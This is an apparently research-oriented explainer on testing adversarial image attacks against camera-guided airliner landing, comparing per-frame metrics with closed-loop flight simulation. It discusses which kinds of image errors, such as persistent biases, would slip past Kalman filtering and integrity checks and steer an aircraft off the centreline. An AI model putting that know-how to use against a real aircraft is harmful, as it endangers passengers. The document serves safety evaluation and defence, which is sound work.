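# Closed-loop simulation for evaluating attacks on vision-guided aircraft landing

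## How does a camera guide an aircraft to a runway, and where does an attack enter?

In vision-based landing, an onboard camera helps guide an aircraft to a runway. Software finds the runway in each image, computes the aircraft's position from the runway's apparent shape, and sends the result to the autopilot or the pilots' displays. The established aids to automatic landing use radio. The instrument landing system (ILS) has transmitters beside the runway, and satellite navigation can also guide a landing with help from a correction station at the airport. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026), which describes a camera-based system at Airbus, lists the weak points of both. Aircraft and vehicles on the ground can disturb the ILS signal, so controllers may have to keep them out of protected areas, which reduces runway capacity. Jamming and spoofing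 can corrupt satellite positions. A camera avoids these problems but needs a neural network to interpret its images, and an attacker who tampers with those images can make the network's output badly wrong.

Engineers can measure the harm from such tampering in two ways. Per-frame metrics score individual images, for instance by the share in which the network still finds the runway (detection rate) or the overlap between the predicted and true runway regions (intersection-over-union, IoU). In a closed-loop simulation, the aircraft flies the whole approach using the disturbed images, and engineers record where it comes down or whether it breaks off the landing. The two measures can disagree because of the steps between the camera image and the aircraft's movement.

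### The approach

On final approach, an airliner lines up with the runway and descends along the glide path, a straight line at about 3 degrees to the ground. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of synthetic runway images, covers the stretch from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, the start of the part of the runway usable for landing. It measures the descent angle from a point on the centreline 305 m beyond the threshold. The simple geometric calculations below assume that the aircraft aims at that point and flies at 140 knots (72 metres per second), a typical airliner speed.

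| Point on the approach | Distance from threshold | Height | Time from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the LARD 2.0 segment | 6,000 m before | 330 m | 83 s before |
| Decision height of 200 ft | 860 m before | 61 m | 12 s before |
| End of the LARD 2.0 segment | 280 m before | 31 m | 4 s before |
| Threshold | 0 m | 16 m | 0 s |
| Start of the flare | about 130 m beyond | 9 m | 2 s after |
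| Touchdown | about 300 to 600 m beyond | 0 m | 4 to 9 s after |

The decision height is the height at which the pilots must have the runway or its lights in sight. If they do not, they stop the descent and climb away, which is called a go-around. The decision height is usually 200 feet for the basic category of ILS approach, and better equipment allows a lower one. On a 3-degree path at this speed, the aircraft descends at nearly 4 metres per second. In the flare, the pilot or autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent to a rate the landing gear can take comfortably. After touchdown, the aircraft brakes and steers along the centreline for a kilometre or more, over roughly half a minute. This is the ground roll. A light aircraft flies the same path at about half the speed, so it has about twice the time.

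### From image to pose

The images in LARD 2.0 measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and its sample scenario uses a camera with a 60-degree field of view. In such an image, a 45 m wide runway is about 7 pixels wide from 6,000 m away and about 140 pixels wide from 280 m away.

A neural network then finds the runway. Bougacha and colleagues describe a three-stage design from the Swiss company Daedalean. In the first stage, a network draws a box around the runway. Software crops the image to that box, and a second network locates the keypoints, typically the four runway corners. The third stage computes the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway (its pose) without machine learning. The Airbus system merges the first two stages by using a network from the YOLO family of fast object detectors, which finds the runway and its corners in a single pass. Klushyn and colleagues added an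 output to this network that gives an ellipse for each corner, within which the true corner probably lies.

The calculation that turns corners into a pose has the name perspective-n-point, or PnP. Aeronautical databases hold the real coordinates of the corners. The computer starts from a guess at the pose, works out where a camera in that pose would show each corner, compares this with where the network placed it, and adjusts the guess until the mismatch is as small as possible. In symbols, it solves

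$$(\hat{R}, \hat{t}) = \arg\min_{R,\,t} \sum_k \left(\hat{y}_k - \pi(X_k, R, t)\right)^{\top} \Sigma_k^{-1} \left(\hat{y}_k - \pi(X_k, R, t)\right)$$

Here $X_k$ is the real position of corner $k$, $\hat{y}_k$ is the network's estimate of its position in the image, and $\pi$ is the camera's projection for orientation $R$ and position $t$. The matrix $\Sigma_k$ describes the uncertainty ellipse, so a corner that the network locates poorly counts for less. Four corners supply eight image coordinates, enough to fix the six unknowns of a pose (three for position, three for orientation). The Airbus design can also take the orientation from the aircraft's inertial sensors, which leaves three unknowns, so two corners are enough.

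PnP can magnify small image errors. With the camera described above and a known orientation, shifting the whole runway by one pixel in the image moves the computed position sideways by about 7 m at 6,000 m, but only 0.3 m at 280 m. Errors in distance are larger. If the computer judged distance from the runway's width alone, a one-pixel error in width would change the result by about 900 m at 6,000 m and 2 m at 280 m. The runway's length in the image helps to reduce this error, but Klushyn and colleagues still found that the calculation amplifies small image errors at long range. Low height causes a separate problem because the camera sees the runway almost edge-on. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, note that PnP becomes sensitive to small errors in the corner positions at low altitudes.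 The effect of a given pixel error therefore depends on where in the approach it happens, which a score in pixels does not show.

### From pose to control surfaces

The computed position jitters from one image to the next, and a controller that followed every jump would fly badly. A Kalman filter smooths it. The filter keeps a running estimate of the aircraft's position and speed, along with a figure for how uncertain that estimate is. Between measurements it moves the estimate forward in line with the aircraft's motion. When a new camera position arrives, it shifts the estimate part of the way towards it. For a single coordinate the rule is

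$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K\,(\text{measurement} - \text{prediction}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction and $R$ now stands for that of the measurement. Suppose the prediction is typically 2 m off and the camera position 4 m off. Then $K$ is 4/(4+16), or 0.2, and one camera position with an error of 10 m drags the estimate only 2 m. If the same 10 m error comes back in every image and $K$ stays the same, though, the estimate is almost 9 m wrong after ten images. Valentin and colleagues point out that the filter assumes random errors of known size with no connection from one moment to the next. A bias, an error that keeps the same direction over many images, breaks that assumption.

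Airbus uses an extended Kalman filter, which handles measurements that depend non-linearly on position. It can combine the camera with satellite navigation, the ILS, the inertial sensors and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. The vision software computes each position from a single image, without smoothing over time, because smoothing would correlate the errors in successive positions and the filter is designed for independent errors.

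The guidance law converts the filtered position into commands for the aircraft. A simple law for sideways control commands a bank angle in proportion to the distance from the centreline, with a second term for how fast that distance is changing. A similar rule adjusts pitch to hold the glide path. The autopilot carries out these commands by moving the ailerons, elevator and rudder, and an automatic throttle holds the speed. The camera then takes its next image from the aircraft's new position, and the cycle repeats. If the position estimate is constantly 5 m too far to the right, the guidance law steers the aircraft left until the estimate reads zero. The aircraft is then 5 m left of the centreline, even though every component after the network is working as designed.

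### Where an attack enters

An adversarial attack is a change to the input of a machine-learning system, chosen to make its output wrong. Fog or a dirty lens can also mislead the network, but they are not chosen for that effect. An attack on a landing system enters through the image. It may make the network miss the runway, detect one that does not exist, or misplace the runway's corners. A missed runway is noticeable because the position estimates stop, but misplaced corners can produce a plausible pose, which the filter and guidance law then act on.

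An attacker can change either the scene in front of the camera or the pixels in the recorded image. A scene change alters something physical, such as the look of a surface or the lighting. The attacker sets it up once, and it must then work through the weather and the lens, at every distance and angle of the approach. Its size also limits its effect. With the camera described above, an object 5 m across covers less than one pixel at 6,000 m and about 16 pixels at 280 m. A pixel change alters the image data after the camera has recorded it, so the attacker can treat each image differently. This requires access to the camera, its data link or the onboard computer, which is a strong assumption for a certified aircraft. Pixel changes are also much easier to study, because a researcher can apply them to stored images.

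Studies must also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only observe outputs or must design the attack on a different network and hope that it still works. The attacker's knowledge of the camera and the aircraft's path also matters. Studies usually assume that the attacker can influence only the images, not the filter, the guidance law, the other sensors or the wind.

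The network's own uncertainty estimates offer only limited protection against its errors. Klushyn and colleagues ran their system on a foggy landing at Charlotte, in conditions unlike its training data. The network failed on several images, and its uncertainty ellipses did not consistently widen to match. A filter that received those estimates would have given bad positions too much weight. Valentin and colleagues likewise warn that predictions in unfamiliar conditions can be highly confident and severely wrong, so they add an integrity monitor, which compares the predicted corners with the known shape of the runway. Neither team tested an attack, but an attacked image is also unlike the training data, and there is little reason to expect the uncertainty estimates to be more reliable when someone is trying to mislead the network.

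Open-loop evaluation feeds the network a fixed set of clean and attacked images and compares its outputs with the correct answers. The outputs don't steer the aircraft, so an error on one image doesn't affect the next image.

Closed-loop evaluation passes the outputs through the filter and the guidance law to a moving aircraft, real or simulated, whose new position determines the next image. An error can therefore grow or shrink during the approach, and the attack is scored by how the aircraft lands.

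### How far camera-based landing has come

A full-size airliner has already landed using image recognition. Airbus's Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) ended in 2020 after more than 500 flights, according to AIN (2020). About 450 of them only gathered video for the algorithms. Six tested the autonomous functions, with five take-offs and landings each, or about thirty landings in total. *Airbus A350 Demonstrates Fully Autonomous Vision-Based Landing* (Warwick) describes the demonstration flight as closed-loop, with software that detected the runway boundary and guided the aircraft down. Thirty landings are enough to show that the method can work but far too few to show how often it fails, and ATTOL did not test attacks.

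Data have since become plentiful. Acubed, an Airbus research unit in California, has collected nearly 23 million images from two test aircraft, according to King Air Magazine's *Pioneering the Future of Aviation Safety*. The dataset used for the network of Klushyn and colleagues holds over a million real images, taken by day and by night, and each sequence runs from about 6,000 m to touchdown. Even so, in June Airbus (2026) described its Vision Landing Application as still in the research phase and "far from commercial certification". *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Optimate, the company's latest automation demonstrator, finished in October 2026 with 500 hours of ground testing.

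Smaller companies are no nearer to a certified landing product, as far as the public record shows. Daedalean is developing landing guidance, but the system it was taking through certification in 2025 detects other aircraft (AIN, 2025). Drones have gone further, and a US Navy test centre has landed an unmanned aircraft on ships without satellite navigation or pilot control. *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (Seapower Magazine, 2026) mentions computer vision that tracks the ship's relative movement, though a ship's deck is a different target from a runway. An "autonomous" landing is also not always camera-guided, and *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* (Walsh, 2026) does not name the sensors that guided a Cessna Caravan to its landing in July 2026.

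For airliners, Airbus plans to use the camera as an additional, independent source of position alongside today's radio aids. In such a system, an attack on the images has to overcome several other sensors that still give correct readings. But Airbus also wants to bring automatic landing to airfields without ground equipment and to places without satellite reception. There the filter would have little besides the camera, the radio altimeter and the inertial sensors. A radio altimeter gives only height and inertial positions drift, so the aircraft's sideways position over the runway would depend almost entirely on the images.

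## What do per-frame metrics measure, and what do they leave out?

Per-frame metrics can score the box around the runway, the runway corners or the aircraft's pose, and researchers average the results over a test set. A good score for the box does not guarantee a good score for the pose.

### Scoring the box

The detection rate depends on what counts as finding the runway. Usually the network's confidence must exceed a set level, and its box must overlap the true box by a minimum amount. IoU measures the overlap:

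$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(\hat{B} \cap B)}{\text{area}(\hat{B} \cup B)}$$

Here $\hat{B}$ is the predicted box and $B$ the true one. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. For $N$ images with one runway each and a minimum overlap $\omega$, the detection rate is

$$D_\omega = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(\text{IoU}_n > \omega)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The same formula appears as the "IoU success rate" in *Recurrent Vision Transformers for Event-Based Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Slow Relative Motions* (2026), which also averages it over ten values of $\omega$ from 0.50 to 0.95.

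The detection rate ignores boxes drawn where there is no runway. Average precision (AP) takes them into account by combining two quantities. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true runways that the network finds. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, work through the calculation on a runway image. They rank the boxes by confidence, add them one at a time and plot precision against recall. AP is the area under that curve, after a step that replaces each precision with the best one at the same or higher recall:

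$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 \max_{\tilde{r} \ge r} p(\tilde{r})\, dr$$

Suppose a test set contains three runways and the network draws four boxes. When the boxes are ranked from most to least confident, the third is wrong and the others are correct. Precision is 1 when the network finds the first and second runways and 3/4 when it finds the third, so AP is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/4, or about 0.92.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes, so it equals AP when the runway is the only class. For mAP50, a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, and for mAP75 the threshold is 0.75. When mAP is written without a number, it often means the average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

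### Scoring the corners and the pose

The simplest keypoint score is the mean distance in pixels between predicted and true corners. Another is object keypoint similarity (OKS), which Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, use at Airbus:

$$\text{OKS} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{k \in V} \exp\left(-\frac{d_k^2}{2 s^2 \kappa_k^2}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the error of corner $k$ in pixels, $s^2$ is the area of the runway's box, and $\kappa_k$ sets the tolerance. With the Airbus value of $\kappa_k = 0.035$, a corner scores 0.5 when its error is about 4% of $s$, which is about 4 pixels for a box 100 pixels square and 16 pixels for one 400 pixels square. The tolerance in pixels therefore grows as the aircraft approaches and the box gets larger.

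The set $V$ includes only the corners that lie inside the image. This is reasonable, since the network cannot locate a corner outside it, but it hides a problem for the landing, because the two near corners leave the image close to the runway. Only 77.7% of the 683 test images show three or more corners, the minimum for computing a full pose from corners alone. Fritsch and colleagues therefore trained the network to find the runway's edges and centreline as well, which raised the share of images with at least three accurately located features from 71.3% to 99.3%. They add that three features do not guarantee a usable pose, and that they did not measure pose accuracy.

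Pose error compares the final output of the vision software with the truth:

$$e_t = \lVert \hat{t} - t \rVert, \qquad \bar{e}_t = \frac{e_t}{\lVert t \rVert}, \qquad e_r = 2\arccos\left(|\langle \hat{q}, q \rangle|\right)$$

The translation error $e_t$ is the straight-line distance between the estimated position $\hat{t}$ and the true position $t$, and $\bar{e}_t$ is that error as a fraction of the distance to the target. The rotation error $e_r$ is the angle between the estimated and true orientations, written as unit quaternions $\hat{q}$ and $q$ (four numbers that describe a rotation). These are the per-frame metrics closest to what the autopilot receives, but $e_t$ combines errors along the runway, across it and in height into one number.

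### From pixels to metres

*Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) uses the pinhole camera model for runway corners. In this model, an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ spans $w = fW/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, roughly twice that of the LARD 2.0 camera, the near edge of a 45 m wide runway spans 90 pixels from 1,000 m away.

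Suppose the network draws a box of the right size but 5 pixels too far to one side. The predicted and true boxes share 85 pixels of width and together cover 95, so the IoU is 85/95, or 0.895. If the aircraft's attitude is known, 5 pixels correspond to 5 × 1,000/2,000, or 2.5 m of sideways error.

If the box is instead in the right place but 5 pixels too wide, the IoU is 90/95, or 0.947, which is a better score. But a computer that estimated distance from the box's width would get 2,000 × 45/95, or 947 m, an error of about 53 m.

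The pattern holds at any distance. For a pure sideways shift, the IoU depends only on the position error $e$ in metres, and equals $(W - e)/(W + e)$. For a box that is too wide, it equals the estimated distance divided by the true one. The usual thresholds therefore allow quite large errors:

| IoU | Sideways error if the box is shifted | Distance error at 1,000 m if the box is too wide |
|---|---|---|
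| 0.50 | 15 m | 500 m |
| 0.75 | 6.4 m | 250 m |
| 0.95 | 1.2 m | 50 m |

A box that just passes the 0.50 threshold can be 15 m off to the side, when the runway's edge is 22.5 m from its centreline. Real systems are more accurate, because a second network usually locates the runway's corners within the box. A larger error in metres is not always more dangerous. The touchdown zone is hundreds of metres long and the runway is 45 m wide, so an aircraft can often land safely with a 50 m error along the runway, but not across it.

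### What the scores are good for

Per-frame scores are quick to compute on modest hardware. In their 2025 work, Valentin and colleagues ran corner-finding networks at 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. At 30 images per second, a network processes 110,000 images in about an hour, and the next version can be tested on exactly the same images.

The scores also help engineers find faults. When the same team changed only the last layers of the EfficientNet network, its mean corner error on LARD images fell from 10.6 pixels to 0.5, strong evidence that the old layers were the problem. The team measured this error on small crops, though, and shrank the image whenever the runway didn't fit, so half a pixel in a crop can be a pixel or more in the camera's own image.

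Training also requires a per-frame score. It reduces a numerical error through many small changes to the network, and flying a simulated approach after each change would be far too slow. Fritsch and colleagues use 1 − OKS as part of that error.

Evidence from road vehicles also suggests that image scores can predict behaviour. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detectors by their scores on stored data and by how well a simulated car drove with them. A metric based on the planner's output had a correlation of 0.78 with the driving score, and metrics based on mAP did clearly better. This is a good reason to keep using mAP to choose between ordinary detectors, but it is weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker can look for errors that do a lot of harm while barely lowering the score. The study also used a single planner, and others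 may rely on different cues, a limitation stated in its conclusion.

### How runway studies score themselves

Much of the public research uses LARD, a dataset first released in 2023. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) describes 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways, 2,221 synthetic test images of 79 runways, and 103 frames from videos of real landings. Every image shows a fully visible runway with its four corners labelled. The synthetic images show clear daylight, but some of the real frames show harder conditions, such as bad weather or darkness. Only the synthetic images come with the camera's position, so researchers can use them to score pose.

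LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. Bougacha and colleagues reserved half of its 260 airports for testing. Their benchmark evaluates only bounding boxes, not corners or pose. One of their YOLO networks scored 0.967 on mAP50, 0.812 on mAP75 and 0.697 on the average over all thresholds, which means that many boxes that pass the loosest threshold do not fit tightly.

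The score also depends on which runways are counted. A second network, trained to detect runways slightly outside the normal approach region as well as inside it, scored 0.627 when only runways inside the region counted and 0.694, with the same boxes, when the others counted too. To make such comparisons steadier, the team introduced an extended mAP, which counts whichever borderline runways give the network its best score.

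A tight box can still be bad for the next stage if it cuts off a corner of the runway. Zouzou and colleagues tested two YOLO detectors that scored 97% and 98% on LARD by mAP, the standard metric. When they also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%. A box one pixel short fails this strict rule, and a softer version gave 47% and 52%. They then enlarged the boxes by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side, which made them more useful for finding corners. The strict score rose to between 53% and 57%, but ordinary mAP fell by 1 to 4 points.

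An early attack study on LARD, *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024), used a different score, "detection error", which is an average over six quantities: distance along the track, vertical and lateral path angles, yaw, pitch and roll. Li and colleagues trained a network partly on attacked images, across five simulated participants that shared network updates but not images. They then altered the test images with seven standard attack algorithms. Detection error rose from 19.5% without an attack to 21.4% with one on synthetic images, and from 26.3% to 29.0% on real frames. When training left out the attacked images, the errors under attack were 43.9% and 48.5%, respectively.

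The defence clearly helped against these attacks, but the team generated its training and test attacks with the same algorithms, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. The score is also hard to translate into a flight path. An average of 21% could come mostly from distance or mostly from lateral angle, which would affect a landing very differently. The figures for real frames are even harder to interpret, because LARD gives no aircraft position for them. The study did not report IoU or include a flight controller.

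In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) measured how image changes affect the position estimate. They rotated LARD 2.0 images, as if the aircraft were banking, and changed their contrast. Both changes happen in normal flight, but Theau and Ducoffe searched for the worst combination within set limits, as an attacker would. A YOLO network located the runway corners, and PnP computed the position from them. An error above 1,000 m counted as a failure.

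On 1,000 unaltered images, the median error was 201 m, or 5.9% of the distance. Even with the correct corners, it was 70 m. The main tests used 100 images, with rotations of up to 10 degrees either way and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal. The best search method pushed the median error past 1,000 m within two seconds of computing per image. A standard attack method, which follows the gradient of the error, stalled at around 500 m and did worse than random guessing, so a test that relied on it would have made the system look safer than it was. Within 2,600 m of the runway, a rotation of about 15 degrees made 90% of images fail, compared with about 30 degrees farther out.

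These results are more relevant to the landing than any box score, but the failure limit is very loose. An estimate that is off by 900 m still passes, even if the aircraft is only 2,000 m from the runway. Theau and Ducoffe also assign an error of 5,000 m whenever the network misses the runway or finds too few corners. A median error above 1,000 m can therefore come from badly wrong positions, which might mislead the autopilot, or from missing positions, which the autopilot would detect. They leave the effect over successive images to future work.

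### What a frame average discards

IoU does not record the direction of an error. In the worked example, a box 5 pixels too far left and one 5 pixels too far right both have an IoU of 0.895, though one would send the aircraft right and the other left. A box 5 pixels too narrow scores 0.944, almost the same as one 5 pixels too wide, but the narrow box makes the runway seem 59 m farther away and the wide one makes it seem 53 m closer.

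Mean corner error has the same weakness. If both near corners move 5 pixels to the right, the position estimate is off by 2.5 m sideways. If they move 5 pixels towards each other, the runway looks 80 pixels wide instead of 90, and the distance estimate is 125 m too long. The mean error is 5 pixels in both cases. A shift shared by all the corners can also be hard to detect. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all the corner errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can still fit the known shape of the runway, so a check based on that shape can miss the error.

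An average error also doesn't show whether the error persists from one frame to the next. If the error alternates between 5 pixels left and 5 pixels right over 100 images, the mean absolute error is 5 pixels, the same as if every error were 5 pixels left. Only the constant error is a bias, which a Kalman filter cannot smooth away. Such biases can also occur without an attack, since Valentin and colleagues noted in 2024 that the errors of a vision system that takes many images per second are typically correlated from one moment to the next. LARD 2.0 cannot reveal these biases because its images come from separate random positions rather than continuous approaches.

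Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, showed that average precision depends little on when an object is detected. A detector that finds an object only in the second half of the frames where it appears gets the same score as one that finds it in every other frame. When they deleted the first five detections of every object in a set of videos, mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while their measure of delay rose from 9.0 frames to 13.8.

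An average gives every image equal weight, but the effect of an error on a landing depends on when it happens. LARD 2.0 takes ten random positions from each of three stretches of the approach, the last of which runs from 2,500 m to 280 m before the threshold. So only about one image in nine comes from the final kilometre, where the aircraft reaches its decision height. A network that missed the runway in every one of those images could still have a detection rate of 89%. Bougacha and colleagues plan to report results separately for each stretch, which would expose such a failure.

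Stored images contain no information about how the aircraft responds, so the same list of errors gets the same score whether the aircraft is an airliner or a light aircraft, whether it flies in calm air or a crosswind, and whether its guidance law corrects gently or sharply.

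## How is a closed-loop landing simulation built, and how far can it be trusted?

A closed-loop simulation includes the aircraft's response by linking a model of the aircraft to software that draws the camera's view, and running the real perception and control code between the two. Errors in the aircraft model or the drawn images can make an attack look more or less dangerous than it would be on a real approach.

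### The simulation loop

One simulated approach runs as follows:

1. Set the aircraft's starting position, attitude and speed, and choose the wind, light and weather.
2. Draw the image that the camera would record from the aircraft's current pose.
3. Apply the attack to the image, or leave the image alone in a clean run. If the attack changes the scene rather than the pixels, add it to the 3D scene before step 2.
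4. Run the real perception code on the image to get a pose.
5. Pass the pose to the Kalman filter, along with the readings of any other sensors.
6. Compute the control commands from the filter's estimate.
7. Move the aircraft model forward to the time of the next image, under those commands and the wind.
8. Return to step 2, until the aircraft touches down, goes around or goes out of control.

In symbols, for image number $k$:

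$$I_k = a(G(x_k, s)), \quad z_k = h(I_k), \quad \hat{x}_k = F(\hat{x}_{k-1}, z_k), \quad u_k = c(\hat{x}_k), \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the aircraft's true state, $s$ is the scene, including light and weather, $G$ is the rendering software, $a$ is the attack, $h$ is the perception code, $F$ is the filter, $c$ is the guidance law and autopilot, $w_k$ is the wind, and $f$ is the aircraft model. An open-loop test uses only the first two equations.

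A simulator can produce continuous video of an approach without closing the loop. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses the Unreal game engine to generate stereo video of approaches to six airports, along with the aircraft's true position at every image. The aircraft follows a path the user sets in advance, so perception errors cannot move it. The user can change the light or weather, or add birds flying across the view, while keeping the path and camera the same, so any change in the perception errors must come from the images. Such a tool can show whether an error persists from one image to the next, but not where the aircraft would land.

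Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues (2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, closed the loop in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*. A real-time computer ran a model of a Boeing 747, a second computer drew the view with Microsoft Flight Simulator 2020, and a third ran the vision software and the filter. The simulated aircraft landed at Toulouse, guided by camera from about 12 km out. The vision software found the runway's centreline with conventional image processing rather than a neural network.

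The loop also needs a rule for images in which the software finds no runway. In that case, the simulator built by Kraïem and colleagues gives the autopilot the aircraft's true position. This is convenient for developing vision software but unsuitable for an attack study, because an attack that prevented the software from detecting the runway would give the autopilot perfect guidance. An attack study has to use the real aircraft's rule, which might be to continue briefly on the inertial sensors and then go around.

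### Clean and attacked pairs

A bad landing in an attacked run may have nothing to do with the attack, since a gust can also push an aircraft off the centreline. Researchers should therefore fly each case twice, with and without the attack, from the same starting state and in the same wind and light. Both runs also need the same random seed, the number that determines which "random" gusts and sensor errors the program generates. For case $i$, the effect of the attack on an outcome $y$, such as the sideways distance from the centreline at touchdown, is

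$$d_i = y_i^{\text{attacked}} - y_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Pairing makes this difference much less noisy. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(d) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_c$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations of the attacked and clean outcomes and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Suppose both are 3 m. With unrelated runs, $\rho$ is 0 and the difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 m. If shared gusts and starting states raise $\rho$ to 0.9, it falls to 1.3 m, and the same precision takes a tenth as many runs. The gain is smaller for an attack that changes the flight so much that the two runs have little in common.

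An attacked landing and a clean one can meet different gusts even if both use the same random seed. This can happen if the program draws gusts and sensor errors from a single random sequence, and skips the draw for a sensor error whenever the network misses the runway. The first miss then changes the gusts that follow. Using a separate sequence for each source of randomness prevents this. Flying the clean case twice with the same seed is a simple test of repeatability, because the two landings should be identical. On a real-time simulator they may differ slightly because the delays between its computers vary, and an attack effect smaller than that difference can't be attributed to the attack.

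A third run, with a non-adversarial pattern in place of the attack, shows how much of the effect comes from the attack's design. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested patches (patterns that cover part of the scene) on a network that finds cars in aerial images. Random patterns lowered the network's confidence by 22% to 29% at one site and by 51% at another. Someone comparing only clean and attacked images would have attributed all of that reduction to the attack's design.

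Kraïem and colleagues compared each camera-guided landing with one from the same starting point in which the autopilot received the aircraft's true position. This separates errors in the vision software from errors in the guidance law. However, both landings used the same model of the 747, and the team had no real 747 flight data to check it against. If the model responded too quickly, both landings would look better than they should.

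### The aircraft, the wind and the flare

The aircraft model must reproduce how fast the aircraft can change direction. Suppose an airliner has to move 5 m sideways and stop there, banking no more than 5 degrees. If the model can change its bank angle instantly, the manoeuvre takes 4.8 seconds. If it rolls at 3 degrees per second, the manoeuvre takes 6.8 seconds, and the aircraft descends another 7 or 8 m in the extra 2 seconds. An overly agile model therefore recovers from a late error that would leave a real aircraft off the centreline. It also follows a false position more quickly, so it can either understate or exaggerate the harm from an attack.

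Flight models vary widely in detail. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) tests drone landings with images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and flight dynamics from NASA's Generic Urban Air Mobility model, which covers movement in all three directions and rotation about all three axes. The combination can run at up to 200 steps per second, or ten steps per image for a camera that takes 20 images per second. *FalconGym* (2025), a simulator for flying small drones through gates, uses a simpler model that treats the drone as a point that accelerates on command. A landing aeroplane needs a more detailed model than this because it must keep its speed up and bank to turn.

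Wind affects the camera images as well as the flight path. At 140 knots, an aircraft in a 15-knot crosswind has to point about 6 degrees into the wind to stay on the centreline. In the LARD 2.0 camera described earlier, this moves the runway about 95 pixels from the middle of the image. A simulation in calm air would leave out both this view and the gusts that the autopilot has to correct for while the attack is misleading it.

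The flare is hard to model because, within a few seconds, the air starts to flow differently around the wing close to the ground, the near corners of the runway leave the image, and the autopilot switches to a new control rule. In the 747 simulator, an extra pitch command starts at about 50 feet and depends on the height and its rate of change. Many aircraft would take that height from a radio altimeter, which an attack on the images cannot affect. If it came from the camera, an estimate 3 m too high would delay the flare by about 0.8 seconds. Stopping the simulation at the decision height avoids these difficulties, but the results then don't cover the touchdown.

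### The images and their timing

Flight simulators such as X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator come with many airports and weather conditions. Game engines such as Unreal take more work, but give researchers control over every object in the scene. A newer method, Gaussian splatting, starts from photographs of a real place. It represents the place as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the photographs. It can then render the place from new positions, though image quality tends to drop far from where the photographs were taken, and the lighting usually stays as it was in the photographs.

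Each image source has quirks that a network can learn to rely on, so a network trained and tested on one simulator's images may do better there than on a real runway. Bougacha and colleagues note that studies of vision-based landing typically use private data or images from a single simulator. An attack can also exploit a quirk of the simulator and fail elsewhere, so it is worth repeating the test with a second simulator.

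Zhu and colleagues warn that plausible images do not make a model of vision errors valid for real flights. They propose a score for whether, for example, simulated desert airports resemble real desert airports more than coastal or mountain ones. The real images came from LARD and YouTube videos, often with an unknown camera and aircraft position, so the team could not match individual real and simulated images. The score therefore reflects general scenery, and a simulator could score well even if its runway edges were too sharp. The team notes that running the same perception software on real and simulated images gives more direct evidence because it compares the software's errors.

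The simulated camera matters as much as the scenery. Kraïem and colleagues tested six visual conditions, including snow, cloud and a view into the sun. In darker images, the sideways position error reached nearly 2 m when the 747 was far from the runway. The aircraft was slower to settle on the centreline but still touched down within about 3 m of it. A camera's automatic exposure can cause similar changes in brightness during an approach, for example when the sun comes out from behind a cloud. A simulator that keeps every image perfectly exposed leaves out these changes.

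Motion blur is usually small but can matter at long range. If the aircraft pitches at 2 degrees per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the image from the LARD 2.0 camera smears by about 0.3 pixels. Vibration can add more. Blur removes fine detail first, so a simulator with perfectly sharp images may overstate the effect of an attack that depends on such detail.

Delay is easy to overlook because many simulators can pause while the network processes an image, whereas a real aircraft keeps moving. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, an airliner flies 14 m and descends 0.75 m before the position reaches the filter. A filter can correct for this if it has the time the camera took the image. Kraïem and colleagues cite an earlier European-Japanese project, VISION, which made this correction by recording the camera's trigger signal. A simulation should include both the delay and the correction, since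 errors in either change how the aircraft responds to a false position.

### Patterns in the scene and patterns on the image

When researchers place a pattern in the 3D scene, the software calculates its size, shape and brightness from each new camera position, but they have to do this themselves if they paste the pattern onto finished images. Shape is a particular problem on an approach because the camera sees the ground at a very shallow angle. With the LARD 2.0 camera, a 5 m square lying flat at the threshold is about 4 pixels wide and 0.3 pixels tall from 1,000 m away, and about 16 pixels wide and 2 pixels tall from 280 m. A pattern pasted onto the images as a square would therefore not match how a square on the ground looks to the camera.

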